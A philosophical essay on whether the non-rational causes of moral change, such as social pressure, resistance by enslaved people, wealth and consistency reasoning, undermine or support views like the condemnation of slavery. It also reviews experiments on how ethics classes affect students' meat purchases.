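Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, uses the case of a cargo pilot to explain the difficulty. The pilot thinks the probability that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles is 0.5. She then studies the gauges and works out that she has enough. Ground control tells her that she has been short of oxygen for the past several minutes, and that pilots in this state do no better than chance at such reasoning. Many philosophers think she should go back to about 0.5.

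That would be correct if her reasoning were an instrument, like a thermometer. Suppose that she gives a claim a probability of *p* and then consults an instrument that gives the right answer with chance *r*, whichever answer is right. If the instrument indicates that the claim is true, its probability becomes

*pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)].

When *r* is 0.5, this reduces to *p*. A worthless instrument leaves her where she started.

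But the pilot was working out what the gauge readings support. If she had thought it through before take-off, she would have agreed that readings like these mean there is enough fuel, and that the state of her brain doesn't affect how much is in the tank. Under standard probability theory, she should therefore rely on the readings and ignore ground control, which sounds reckless. She could avoid this result by treating her own judgment about the readings as an instrument, but the formula then returns her to 0.5 only if she began with no idea what the readings support. If it was rational to begin there, the readings by themselves support neither answer, and her judgment that they support one is wrong.

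Schoenfield concludes that the instrument model cannot cover uncertainty about what it is rational to believe. She sketches an alternative that distinguishes the confidence a person would express immediately from the confidence she would reach on careful reflection. Until the pilot learns about the oxygen, her immediate confidence follows her reflective confidence, as it might follow an expert's. Schoenfield also points to a 2025 proposal by Staffel that separates the attitudes people have while still reasoning from those they end up with.

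The difficulty carries over to moral arguments. If a woman condemns slavery because it strikes her as wrong, her reaction is much like an instrument reading, and showing that it does not depend on the truth can give her reason to return to her prior credence. If she condemns it because she has read Douglass and followed his argument, a debunker has to say that her upbringing impaired her judgment of arguments, as lack of oxygen impairs a pilot's. Theorists have not settled how she should respond. She can at least ask for evidence of the impairment, and the mere fact that she had a particular upbringing is weaker evidence than ground control had about the pilot.

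### Views that spread through social pressure

Someone who defended slavery at work today would probably lose her job. This pressure is an obvious reason to doubt that the consensus against slavery is strong evidence that slavery is wrong.

Joshi, in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, argues that social pressure is likely to distort a belief when three conditions hold:

- Being wrong costs the individual next to nothing.
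- Other people watch closely what she believes, and reward or punish her for it.
- The evidence is complicated enough that nobody can easily check the answer.

Joshi gives the example of Susan, who thinks man-made climate change isn't real. Getting climate policy wrong may be disastrous for a society, but Susan's opinion has no effect on the policy, so her mistake does her no harm. If she changed her mind, she might lose friends. Her memory and her choice of what to read are biased toward the belief that suits her, without her intending or noticing it, and it seems to her that she has followed the evidence. Joshi thinks such a belief was never justified, so someone who learns about the psychology discovers a fault the belief already had.

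Most beliefs fail at least one condition, so the argument's scope is limited, which is one of its merits. A patient who is wrong about antibiotics may die. Anyone can look up who was prime minister in 2000. People who say that aliens built the pyramids get odd looks, but nobody's standing in a community depends on the question, and scholars can study it without fear.

Today's condemnation of slavery meets the conditions about cost and scrutiny, but it is less clear whether it meets the one about complexity. Joshi remarks that, judged by our current moral views, nobody ever needed the latest moral philosophy to see that slavery was impermissible. But under the independence requirement, someone testing that belief cannot rely on how the matter looks to her. She can use non-moral facts that are easy to check, such as that enslaved people suffered and kept running away. A community would have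 trouble getting its members to deny such facts for long. Defenders of slavery could not deny that slaves ran away, so Cartwright invented a disease to explain it.

The planter does worse on all three conditions. Other people suffered for his mistake, his neighbors would not tolerate doubts, and a large literature of scripture and race science made a simple question look difficult. His view also served his interests. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip imagines a billionaire who sincerely believes that income tax is theft and has fairly sophisticated arguments for it. Because the belief fits his interests so neatly, they probably biased his inquiries. In Worsnip's view, once the billionaire realizes this, he should be less confident that income tax is theft, as well as less confident that he has reasoned well.

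By this test, the white Northerners who opposed slavery in the territories to protect their wages are suspect too, but the early abolitionists are less so. In October 1835 a crowd in Boston seized the abolitionist editor William Lloyd Garrison and led him through the streets on a rope. The fact that he endured this makes convenience and conformity less likely explanations of his opinion, though it does not show that he was right, since fanatics also endure such things.

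Social pressure also affects how strongly agreement supports a claim. Two people might each have a 0.9 chance of accepting a claim if it is true and a 0.3 chance if it is false. If they judge it independently and both accept it, the probability that it is true rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If one copies the other, it rises only to 0.75. When a million people condemn slavery because their neighbors do, their agreement adds very little evidence to the judgments of the few who first thought about it.

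Joshi also argues that whatever misled people in slaveholding societies about slavery may be misleading us about something else. Those people had the evidence they needed to see that slavery was wrong, and human psychology cannot have changed much since.

### Claims that could not have been false

All these calculations depend on how likely people are to believe a claim if it is false. That likelihood is hard to interpret for basic moral truths. Many philosophers think such truths are necessary, meaning they hold however the world might have been. If it is necessarily wrong to treat people the way slaveholders did, asking what people would have believed if it had been permissible is like asking what they would have believed if 236 and 582 did not add up to 818.

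The sum comes from *The Archimedean Urge* (Srinivasan 2015), which suggests testing instead whether a person could easily have come to believe the opposite by a similar method. Someone who is bad at arithmetic gives up on the addition, guesses, and happens to hit on 818. His belief could not have been false, but he fails the test because he could easily have guessed another number. A child who believes whatever the adults around her believe also fails if she could easily have grown up among adults who approved of slavery. Someone who relies on what enslaved people reported does better, since their reports could not easily have favored slavery.

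Whether a method counts as reliable depends on how one describes it. McBrayer gives the example of the human tendency to sense that someone else is nearby, which is reliable about other people but very unreliable about fairies, trolls and goblins.

Another answer uses probabilities. A student who has not done the sum may reasonably be unsure whether the answer is 818, and she can ask how likely a calculator is to show 818 if that is the answer and if it isn't. Here "if it isn't" expresses her uncertainty about the sum, not the idea of a world with different arithmetic. Standard probability theory gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1, but theorists already relax this requirement to allow for uncertainty about logic, as Schoenfield notes. A person who is unsure about a moral principle needs the same allowance.

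### Whether the argument debunks everything

Some versions of the argument do rule out justified beliefs. Suppose a belief were justified only if its holder would have given it up had it been false. Egeland takes from White a case in which jurors' belief fails this condition. The jurors have fingerprints, eyewitnesses and DNA against a defendant, and they are right to reject the theory that someone planted all this evidence. But if someone had planted it, they would have seen the same evidence and rejected the theory just as firmly.

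Vavova avoids this result by requiring positive evidence of error, not just the possibility of it, before people must lose confidence. A stricter rule would have people lose confidence whenever they lack independent reason to think themselves reliable. Nobody can meet that standard for their senses and reasoning as a whole, because they would have nothing left to check them with. Under Vavova's rule, a friend who remarks that we might all be brains in vats gives her guest no reason to worry. She does give him a reason if she owns the equipment for putting brains in vats and says that she flipped a coin yesterday to decide whether to use it on him.

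Within morality, it is harder to limit the argument to its intended targets. Kahane notes that the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer traces common views on abortion and euthanasia to two thousand years of Christianity. Nietzsche would have traced utilitarianism to the same source. Kahane sees a similar problem for the psychologist Joshua Greene, who suggests that people feel little for distant children in need because our ancestors never met anyone so far away. Evolution also explains why people care about anyone else at all, so the explanation gives as much reason to care about nobody as about everybody. Kahane compares this to a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his own backyard. His backyard is nothing special, but if counting grass is pointless, counting all the grass in the world would be no better.

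Abolitionists, too, extended an existing concern. Slaveholders cared about their own families and neighbors, and abolitionists asked them to care about slaves as well. Debunking the original concern would also debunk its extension. Joyce and Sharon Street have argued on evolutionary grounds that realists face this problem across all of morality. Kahane thinks their argument has considerable force, but he doubts that evolution alone can explain moral beliefs that vary so much between cultures. If evolution explains only some of them, and we can roughly tell which, we should lower our confidence in proportion.

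Vavova's rule suggests a further limit, because a person who sets aside all her moral beliefs at once has no idea what the moral truth is like and so cannot tell whether evolution or history has led people away from it. Someone who asks only about the change in views on slavery can still judge it by her other moral beliefs.

### Whether the argument defeats itself

Debunkers rely on premises about what knowledge and justification require. No experiment establishes these premises, and Srinivasan points out that belief in them has causes too. She cites a study in which Westerners were more inclined than South Asians to accept arguments about brains in vats. If a cultural origin discredits a philosophical judgment, it also discredits the judgments debunkers rely on, so by their own standards they have no reason to accept their conclusion.

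Srinivasan does not think this settles the matter. A self-defeating argument can have a true conclusion, and if the rest of us share the debunker's premises, our judgments may be unjustified by our own standards. In a later paper, *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (Srinivasan 2019), she argues that treating critical histories as attacks on justification is less promising than it first seems.

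Her objection is most serious for people who distrust philosophical judgments in general. Someone who doubts one moral view because of how it spread needs only modest premises, such as that a coin toss is not a reliable way to find the truth. That premise also has a cultural history, but nobody has given an independent reason to think it mistaken, so a rule like Vavova's lets the debunker keep it. A debunker who claimed that every belief with a cultural origin is unjustified would have no such defense, because that claim has a cultural origin too.

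Even modest debunkers need the disputed premise that evidence of unreliability can take away a belief's justification. Srinivasan describes a student who sees a red book on a laboratory table. Her chemistry teacher, whom she has every reason to trust, mistakenly tells her that a red light is shining on it. Most philosophers would say she should stop believing the book is red. Some disagree and think she may dismiss what he says, because she saw the book correctly. Others think she may go on believing the book is red while also believing that she is not justified in doing so. Anyone who finds both alternatives unreasonable already accepts the premise.

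## The view that non-rational causes can support a moral view

If evidence of unreliability can weaken the support for a belief, evidence of reliability should be able to strengthen it. Philosophers who hold the third position think this can happen even when a moral view spread through anger, struggle, wealth or new contacts instead of argument. A tenant angry about a rent increase may demand to see the accounts and discover that her landlord has overcharged her for years. Her anger was not evidence that he had cheated her, but she would not have found out without it. Whole societies may discover wrongs in a similar way.

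### Smyth's history of emancipatory values

Smyth wants to explain what he calls emancipatory values. People who hold them care about those at the bottom of a hierarchy and want to free them from domination. People with "natural order" values don't mind domination because they think that those at the bottom belong there by nature, as Aristotle thought slaves did. Natural order values prevailed for most of history, and Smyth dates the wide acceptance of emancipatory values to 1948 at the earliest. He thinks that many political opponents now share them. For example, someone who would keep migrants out to protect the jobs of the poorest citizens is appealing to emancipatory values, even if he is wrong about the jobs, while someone who would keep them out because he thinks they are inferior holds natural order values.

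Smyth distinguishes what triggered the new values from three conditions that made them possible.

One cause was a new attention to inner life, which Smyth traces to Luther's insistence on a personal relation with God and to the eighteenth-century novel. An army officer told Rousseau that he had never wept "such delicious tears" as over the heroine's death in *Julie*. The historian Lynn Hunt thinks that novels widened readers' sympathy for others. Smyth doubts this, because most of the main characters were women, yet European countries gave women full rights last. Readers' main urge was to write down their own reactions, and he infers from this that they had learned to value inner experience, and that only people who value it will see suffering as a basic evil.

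People also needed what the political scientist Christian Welzel calls action resources, such as income, tools and literacy. Freedom is worth more to someone who has the means to use it, and new ideas are harder to suppress in a prosperous population. German nobles killed about 100,000 of the 300,000 peasants who rebelled in 1524 and 1525. Smyth says that most of the rebels of 1848 suffered nothing worse than exile, but this understates the violence, since some 2,000 people died when imperial troops retook Vienna that year. Finally, people had to be able to reach each other. A poor woman in the north of England who heard about the suffrage movement could take a train to London and join it, which her grandmother could not have done.

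The trigger was severe oppression. Smyth's examples include the massacres of the Reformation, chattel slavery and the two world wars. People under attack looked for a defense, and the ideal of emancipation was the most effective one they found. In a letter to the planters during the slave revolt in Haiti, rebel leaders wrote that the planters had no right over the slaves except that of being stronger and more barbaric.

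From this history Smyth draws an argument:

1. Natural order values generally flourish only where most people cannot fully use their ordinary capacities to feel, think and deal with others, because they are poor, isolated and discouraged from expressing what goes on inside them.
2. In no other field does knowledge grow under such conditions. Hunger and isolation do not improve a society's mathematics.
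3. So there is reason to distrust natural order values, and more reason for confidence in the values that replace them when the conditions lift.

Smyth thinks this history supports its outcome even though argument plays hardly any part in it. He calls his account sketchy and his conclusion cautious.

### What such a history may assume and what it can show

Smyth accepts a version of the independence requirement, so his history can't assume that emancipatory values are correct. He wants signs of moral progress that people with other moral views can also see, just as someone who rejects modern medical theory can still see that people live longer than they used to. He doesn't require these signs to convince everyone, since a person who doubts that disease exists won't recognize medical progress either.

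The rule also excludes the popular argument that the history of emancipatory values supports them because they protect the vulnerable, which is good. A planter could argue in the same way for natural order values, which kept people like him in charge. Queloz, in *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering*, argues that tracing a value to an important practical need, instead of a sinister motive, can support it. Whether such a history satisfies Smyth depends on who recognizes the need. Planters knew that people need protection from violence, but they did not agree that slaves needed protection from planters.

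Smyth also argues that a history can at best show that a new view is better placed than the old one, because it describes a move from one to the other. For example, modern medicine has to save more lives than the theory that bad air causes disease, but it doesn't have to save any particular number. The Blog of the APA similarly treats moral progress as a claim that things are better than they were, not that they are now great.

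An example with invented numbers illustrates this limit. An inquirer gives the old view a probability of 0.2 and the new view 0.2, leaving 0.6 for views nobody has considered yet. A history that favors the new view over the old by three to one, and has no bearing on the rest, changes the probability of the old view to 0.1 and that of the new view to 0.3. The new view is now three times as probable as the old one, but at 0.3 it is still probably wrong.

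### Whether anger discredits the result

Nietzsche also traced modern morality to the resentment of the oppressed, but he meant this as an attack on it. In his account, the oppressed classes of ancient Rome reversed their rulers' values out of vengeful fury. Neil Sinhababu's *Vengeful Thinking and Moral Epistemology* explains how anti-realists could use such a story against one kind of moral realism, because beliefs formed this way are unlikely to be true.

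Smyth agrees with Nietzsche about the fear and resentment but denies that they invalidate the result. He also rejects the common claim that self-interest distorts moral belief, arguing that self-interested anger drove much of the resistance in the history he recounts. This shows that self-interest helped the resistance, but that is a sign of good judgment only if the resisters were right, and he cannot assume that under his own rule.

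He could give a stronger answer by pointing out that slaves had better evidence than their owners. A test for suspicious convenience counts equally against both, because a slave's belief that slavery is wrong suits him as much as the opposite belief suits his owner. But an owner could easily be mistaken about whether his slaves were content, and the slaves could hardly be. Their anger gave them a motive to tell others what they already knew.

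### Why argument failed to move slavery's defenders

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar position by asking how well moral argument worked during the slavery debate. In a 2015 address, *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices*, she finds that slavery's advocates were largely unmoved by the methods that white abolitionists relied on and that moral philosophers still use.

Abolitionists often appealed to the Golden Rule. Slaveholders accepted the rule but disputed what it required. Richard Furman, a Baptist minister in South Carolina, pointed out in 1822 that a father may want his son to obey him without being obliged to obey his son. Other ministers took the rule to mean that a master should treat his slaves as he would want a master to treat him, which made it a rule about kindness.

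Role reversal did no better. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin replied to a congressman's defense of slavery by having an invented Algerian official use the same arguments to defend enslaving Christians. The parody works on readers who think Africans and Europeans are alike in the ways that matter. A slaveholder who thought Africans fit only for slavery could find it funny and still see no parallel.

Reflective equilibrium did not clearly favor the abolitionists either, because white abolitionists shared many premises with their opponents. They revered a Bible in which the patriarchs own slaves, most of them assumed that husbands should govern wives, and many thought black people inferior. Like the planter of 1750, someone who started from these premises could make their beliefs consistent and still accept slavery.

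Anderson blames unaccountable power, which she thinks biases even well-meaning people. The French philosopher Condorcet believed that slavery violated human rights but wanted to phase it out over decades. He imagined that slaves freed at once would take revenge and wreck the colonies, and that their former masters, whose cruelty he knew about, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. Yet he demanded equal rights for women immediately. Anderson treats this difference as a sign of bias in the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*. The comparison is suggestive, but Condorcet could have replied that he expected the two reforms to have different consequences.

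### Resistance and experiments in living

Anderson's remedy is "contention", her term for escapes, sabotage, boycotts, petitions and other actions that make it hard for the powerful to carry on as usual. She compares these techniques to double-blind drug trials. Blinding does not guarantee the right result, but it removes a known source of bias, so researchers can trust a blinded trial more even before they know whether the drug works. If the comparison holds, we can trust a moral change more because of how it came about, and we don't have to assume first that it was for the better.

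Resistance, even breaking tools, could correct a bias because it carried information. Slaveholders wrote at length that their slaves were happier than Northern wage workers. But slaves kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not go south in any numbers to become slaves. This is strong evidence against the slaveholders' claim, and it requires no moral premise.

Anderson also thinks that societies test moral principles by living under them, in what John Stuart Mill called experiments in living. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) examines such experiments in the labor systems that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. White observers saw food production fall and freed people refuse long hours, and concluded that former slaves were lazy. But the freed people had switched from sugar to crops their families could eat and were trying to be their own bosses, which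 white republicans regarded as the essence of freedom when other whites did it. By contesting the terms of their labor, freed people won more freedom than the arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them, and they partly corrected racist perceptions.

Some of the results were clear. When full emancipation came to the British Caribbean in 1838, the massacres that opponents had predicted did not happen. But Haitian forces had killed most of the remaining French colonists in 1804, and defenders of slavery cited this for decades, usually without mentioning the French violence that came before it. Both sides could cite an experiment that supported their view, which is why Anderson wants everyone affected to help interpret the results.

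### Tam on the limits of moral reasoning

Anderson also applies her account to Britain's campaign against the slave trade. She opens a lecture on it with John Newton, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. Newton was a deeply religious man who worked in the trade without moral scruples and looked back on it with horror once abolitionists had begun to challenge it. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Tam thinks the British case fits Anderson's account badly. Newton may have changed his mind before the movement began. Most campaigners between 1787 and 1807 were white Britons addressing other white Britons, and former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano were a small minority. Tam also thinks there was little moral error to correct, because the public already knew that slavery was evil but did nothing about it.

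Tam explains their apathy by social norms. She adopts Margaret Gilbert's account, on which the members of a group jointly commit to a norm and owe it to each other to conform, whatever they think privately. Under segregation, many Southern restaurants and hotels turned away black customers even though serving them would have made more money. Some of these businesses later lobbied for the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed the practice. Their owners needed their white neighbors to stop expecting them to discriminate, rather than better moral arguments.

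In Tam's view, British abolitionists changed such expectations by appealing to national honor. Both sides took pride in British freedom, which defenders of the slave trade understood as the freedom to buy and sell and abolitionists understood as freedom from arbitrary power. After Lord Mansfield ruled in 1772 that an owner could not forcibly ship a slave out of England, abolitionists could present slavery as a colonial corruption of English law.

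If Tam is right, much of the change in Britain was in conduct, and its causes have little bearing on whether people were justified in condemning slavery, because they already condemned it. National honor does not track right and wrong either, since by Tam's own account Britons had earlier supported the slave trade for the glory of the empire. She accepts that a group whose members are all ignorant of a wrong cannot correct it by reasoning about who they are, and also needs moral claims from outsiders.

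But her claim that the public already knew is doubtful. She herself quotes the writer Robert Bisset, who recalled in 1805 that the whole nation had thought slavery necessary and that no opponent of arbitrary power had "ever questioned the justice of Negro slavery". Historians also dispute Britain's motives. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, attributes the movement's timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath.

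### The slave-owner's matching story

A slave-owner who argued in a circle would break Smyth's rule, but he might be able to match Smyth's history with another history that follows the rule.

Southern writers came close to making this argument. Senator James Henry Hammond of South Carolina argued in 1858 that every society needs a class to do the menial work so that another can lead "progress, civilization, and refinement". George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, argued that free workers were worse off than slaves. Together, these claims suggest that abolitionism appeals to people whom factory life has left exhausted and alone, while those with the leisure to read and reflect accept a natural hierarchy. This explanation doesn't assume that slavery is right, and it uses Smyth's own standard.

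The slave-owner's story fits the facts poorly. People escaped from slavery, not into it, which shows that free workers did not envy slaves, and the burning of pamphlets suggests that the society was not one that reflected at leisure. Smyth's rule therefore can't stop a slave-owner from telling a matching story, but it requires him to tell one that others can test.

### Whether the standard is neutral

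The white South is also a problem for Smyth. In 1860 about two thirds of the people in the slave states were white. Most of the white adults could read, they had newspapers and railroads, and few were starving, yet most of them supported slavery. Smyth can reply that slaves could not use their capacities, but that is true of slaves in any slave society. If that is enough to establish his first step, the step is nearly true by definition.

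A planter might also ask why slaves' capacities should count. Smyth can answer that slaves were the best witnesses to slavery, and that ignoring them was like a doctor ignoring a patient's symptoms. This answer doesn't assume that slaves matter as much as anyone else, which is the point in dispute. To reject it, the planter would have to claim that slaves could not observe and report what happened to them, which anyone who read Douglass could see was false.

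That makes the standard fairly neutral but also narrower. It counts against views that people protect by silencing witnesses, but it does not show that introspection or train travel improves moral judgment. Benedictine monks gave up property, travel and much conversation because they thought this would help them to live rightly. They may have been mistaken, but Smyth cannot simply assume that they were.

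Wealth raises a different difficulty, because people may have come to want freedom more once they had the means to use it, without learning anything about morality, just as people who move to a cold country come to want coats. In that case, wealth would explain the spread of emancipatory values whether or not those values are correct.

Anderson's comparison with drug trials faces a similar objection. She takes morality to consist of principles that people can will together, so she regards mass opposition to slavery as very strong evidence against it. But white Virginians organized on a large scale against school integration in the 1950s, and one county closed its public schools for five years to avoid it. Anderson can reply that contention corrects bias only when it comes from people without power. But deciding whose opposition counts seems to require a moral view about who is entitled to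 a say. In *Vindicating universalism*, Blunden and Lane (2024) argue that Anderson and the philosopher Philip Kitcher try to judge moral changes purely by the form of the method that produced them, but implicitly rely on substantive commitments. The objection doesn't affect the evidence from runaway slaves, because that evidence concerned what slavery was like, not who should have a say.

Kitcher can be read as going further than Anderson. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) discusses an interpretation on which a change counts as progress solely because the right kind of conversation produced it. In this conversation, everyone affected takes part, knows the facts and treats the others with sympathy as equals. The cause of a change would then determine whether it was for the better, and there would be no further truth for the conversation to discover. But philosophers would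 identify the right kind of conversation by studying abolition and other changes they already regard as progress, so they could not use it to reassure someone who doubts that those changes were progress.

### Factory farming and the choice of cases

Literacy, wealth and connection do not always improve how a society treats those in its power. Rich and connected societies developed factory farming, and slaughterhouses now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year worldwide, most of them chickens. Animal Charity Evaluators compares Britain's stake in slavery in the late eighteenth century with today's stake in animal agriculture, and notes that farmed animals cannot speak for themselves. Smyth himself says that technology and resources encouraged some of the worst oppression in the history he describes.

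Factory farming does not contradict Smyth's argument. He claims that a view is suspect if it depends on suppressing people's capacities, not that every view is sound if it spreads where people can use them. The objection also assumes that factory farming is wrong, so it has no force for anyone who thinks the practice acceptable. But the argument offers little reassurance, since anyone who thinks factory farming is a grave wrong must conclude that a society can meet all of Smyth's conditions and still make a serious moral mistake.

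Victims who cannot protest are a problem for Anderson, whose method depends on the oppressed making themselves heard. Kitcher worries about a related case, in which women who have learned to accept a restricted role do not complain, so even a well-run conversation never addresses their situation. Animals cannot join a conversation at all. They can still provide evidence, and researchers have measured how heavy a door a hen will push open to reach a nest, but somebody else has to decide to run the experiment. Parliament restricted cruelty to cattle in 1822 and child labor in factories in 1833 without mass resistance by the victims, so such resistance cannot be the only way to correct the biases of the powerful.

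Anderson also has fewer independent cases than she may seem to. Abolitionists in Haiti, Jamaica, Britain and the United States read about the other countries, so these are not four separate trials. Nearly everyone now also thinks these cases ended well. To learn whether contention makes good outcomes more likely, one would also have to count mass movements that spread bad views, such as the Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s, which had millions of members. Her evidence supports the smaller claim that resistance exposed particular falsehoods about slaves that argument among whites had not corrected.

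### Whether circular support is always a fault

Smyth mentions one philosopher, Kieran Setiya, who sees no problem with relying on a moral belief to defend the process that produced it. This view has some merit, since people have to rely on their senses in the same way. If a woman condemns slavery because of what it does to people, her evidence that it is wrong is also evidence that those who approved of it judged badly. If she had to set this evidence aside whenever a planter disputed it, he would be deciding what she may believe. Although the planter can defend his own view in the same way, he lacks the evidence she has.

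This may be right about what she is entitled to believe, at least while she has no independent reason to distrust her judgment. But it doesn't help an undecided person who hears the same speech from both of them.

A circular test is still useful if people can fail it. Many Protestant planters believed that ordinary people learn God's will by reading the Bible, yet they lived under laws against teaching slaves to read. By their own account of how people learn right from wrong, they were preventing millions of people from learning it.

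## How far argument caused past moral changes

Debunkers and their opponents often disagree about what caused a moral change before they consider whether it was justified. Debunkers may hold that Britons turned against slavery because sugar was no longer profitable, while their opponents may hold that Britons did so because they learned what slavery was like. The evidence for either claim is weaker than one might expect.

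### Kumar and Campbell on consistency

The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell think argument plays a large part in moral change. In *A Better Ape* (2022) and several earlier papers, they describe "consistency reasoning". It begins when a person judges particular cases differently even though, by her own standards, she regards them as alike in every morally relevant way. A woman might be horrified to find a dog shut in a crate too small to turn round in, yet buy pork from a farm that keeps its sows like that. If she can think of no relevant difference between the animals, she can either accept the inconsistency, and admit that she has no good reason for either judgment, or revise the judgment she finds harder to defend.

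She could also become consistent by caring less about dogs, much as Calhoun became consistent by rejecting human equality. Kumar and Campbell think that accurate factual beliefs make this less likely. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) describes two kinds of belief that matter in their model. The first kind is about what the members of a group are like, such as that women can excel in high-status jobs. People who exclude a group usually point to a difference that would justify it, so they lose their excuse when they learn that the difference doesn't exist. The second kind is about how a group is treated, such as what happens to pigs on factory farms. Learning this makes the sow's case look more like the dog's. Kumar and Campbell add that people need institutions in which they can reason together. They claim only a tendency, since accurate information can also reveal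 a real difference between two cases.

If the model is right, many people who took part in past moral changes had justification for their new views. Kumar and Campbell also expect such changes to last longer than changes due to fashion or prestige, because people understand the reasons for them.

Rehren and Blunden distinguish two ways in which reasoning could bring about moral progress. Reasoning is a direct cause if so many people reason their way to a better view that their individual changes add up to a change in the society. It is an indirect cause if only a few people do so and the view then reaches everyone else by other means, such as law, rhetoric or conformity. Kumar and Campbell defend the claim that reasoning is a direct cause. Rehren and Blunden conclude that nobody knows whether this claim is true, and that the evidence so far gives no reason to change one's mind in either direction.

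They also ask how much of a moral change reasoning must cause to count as an important cause. A tenth of the decline in hostility to gay people in North America and Western Europe over the last fifty years might be enough, but half a percent probably would not be.

### Trolley cases

Defenders of the direct version rely partly on experiments that seem to show that reasoning changes moral beliefs in general. Rehren and Blunden call these experiments the general line of evidence. Kumar and Campbell cite three papers, all about the order in which people read moral dilemmas.

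In one of them, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) used versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people at the cost of one life. In "Push" cases, the agent saves the five by killing the one through direct physical contact. In "Switch" cases, the one person dies as a side effect, without any contact. Participants read cases of both kinds in random order and rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. Compared with people who read Switch first, those who read Push first were more likely to give the two the same rating, and they rated Switch half a point worse on average. According to Kumar and Campbell, this happened because readers saw no relevant difference between the cases and brought their second judgment into line with their first.

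Rehren and Blunden doubt that the experiment has much to do with consistency reasoning. Its designers were not testing for such reasoning, and psychologists have proposed other explanations, such as that the first dilemma draws readers' attention to a certain causal structure, which they then apply to the second. Trolley cases may also be a poor guide to how people think about race or gender. The effect was also only half a point, less than a tenth of the scale, whereas people who turned against slavery went from thinking it just to thinking it unjust.

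Small effects could accumulate. Moving from mild approval to mild disapproval on this scale takes two points, or four shifts of half a point. But people would have to reason about the subject repeatedly, each shift would have to go the same way, and none could fade. Rehren and Blunden know of no research that measures how often people reason about moral questions in daily life or how long the results last. Rehren also reviewed experiments on reflection more generally, and most studies that prompted or hindered it found no significant effect on moral judgment.

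If Kumar and Campbell are right about what happens in these experiments, their view faces another problem, because consistency reasoning may change people's minds without tracking the truth. A reader's verdict on Switch depends partly on whether she read Push first, which has nothing to do with whether the action is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* notes that even professional philosophers are prone to this order effect. Consistency reasoning might still track the truth if something else, such as better factual information, determines which judgment people revise.

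### Students who read about eating meat

Better evidence that moral instruction can change conduct comes from a university cafeteria. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, reports an experiment with 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article by James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of farmed animals. The rest read an article by Peter Singer on giving to charity. Each group discussed its article for fifty minutes with a teaching assistant and received a link to an optional film.

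The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts for food that 495 of the students had bought on campus before and after the class. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52 percent in the other group. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43 percent of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the second. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, but many students bought somewhat less meat.

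Schwitzgebel had predicted that purchases would not change, because ethics professors are more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong but report eating it about as often. His prediction makes the result more convincing, but the study has several weaknesses. Assignment to the groups was only partly random, and every assistant who taught the meat classes was a vegetarian. The researchers also gave students meal vouchers, and about a tenth of those who used them chose a vegetarian or vegan meal, whichever article they had read, though only a third of the students used their vouchers.

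It is also unclear how much of the effect was due to argument. Students who thought eating meat unethical bought only slightly less of it. The correlation was −0.13, so differences of opinion account for less than 2 percent of the variation in purchases. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that instruction may have worked through argument and facts, through emotion, or through the example of teachers and classmates. By contrast, students who read Singer's article against spending on luxuries were afterwards less inclined to avoid such spending than students who had read about meat.

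In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer repeated their study with changes designed to separate some of these influences. They had 730 students read and discuss Rachels, showed about half of them a film with footage from factory farms, and used mostly non-vegetarian assistants. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, and the film made no detectable difference. Meat fell from 30 to 23 percent of all purchases, but hardly changed among students who were not taking the courses. It fell from 30 to 21 percent with the film and from 30 to 25 percent without it, though the smaller drop was only just statistically significant. Meat purchases also fell among students with non-vegetarian assistants.

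This time the researchers had registered their main tests in advance, but they had receipts for only 113 students, which gave them about an even chance of detecting an effect as small as the earlier one. They also saw signs of social influence. At the end of class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, and the share who did ranged from 5 to 79 percent across classes. In one class, a student stood up and announced they would pledge, and others seemed to follow.

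An experiment at Occidental College, also in California, had a similar result with a lecture on climate and health instead of the treatment of animals. Economics students who heard the lecture reduced the share of their meals containing meat from about 58 to 54 percent. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the first results showed the effect fading by the end of the year. But *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up that found a drop of 5.6 percentage points lasting three years.

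Hankins and colleagues also ran two small experiments. In Edinburgh, 73 percent of people who watched a film about the environmental cost of animal farming used a free voucher for a vegetarian or vegan meal, compared with 29 percent of those who watched a film about renewable energy. In Cambridge, about a fifth of students who watched a film on the environment or ethics of animal farming chose a plant-based dinner, compared with nobody in the control group. But the experiments involved only 39 and 102 people, respectively, and each measured a single meal.

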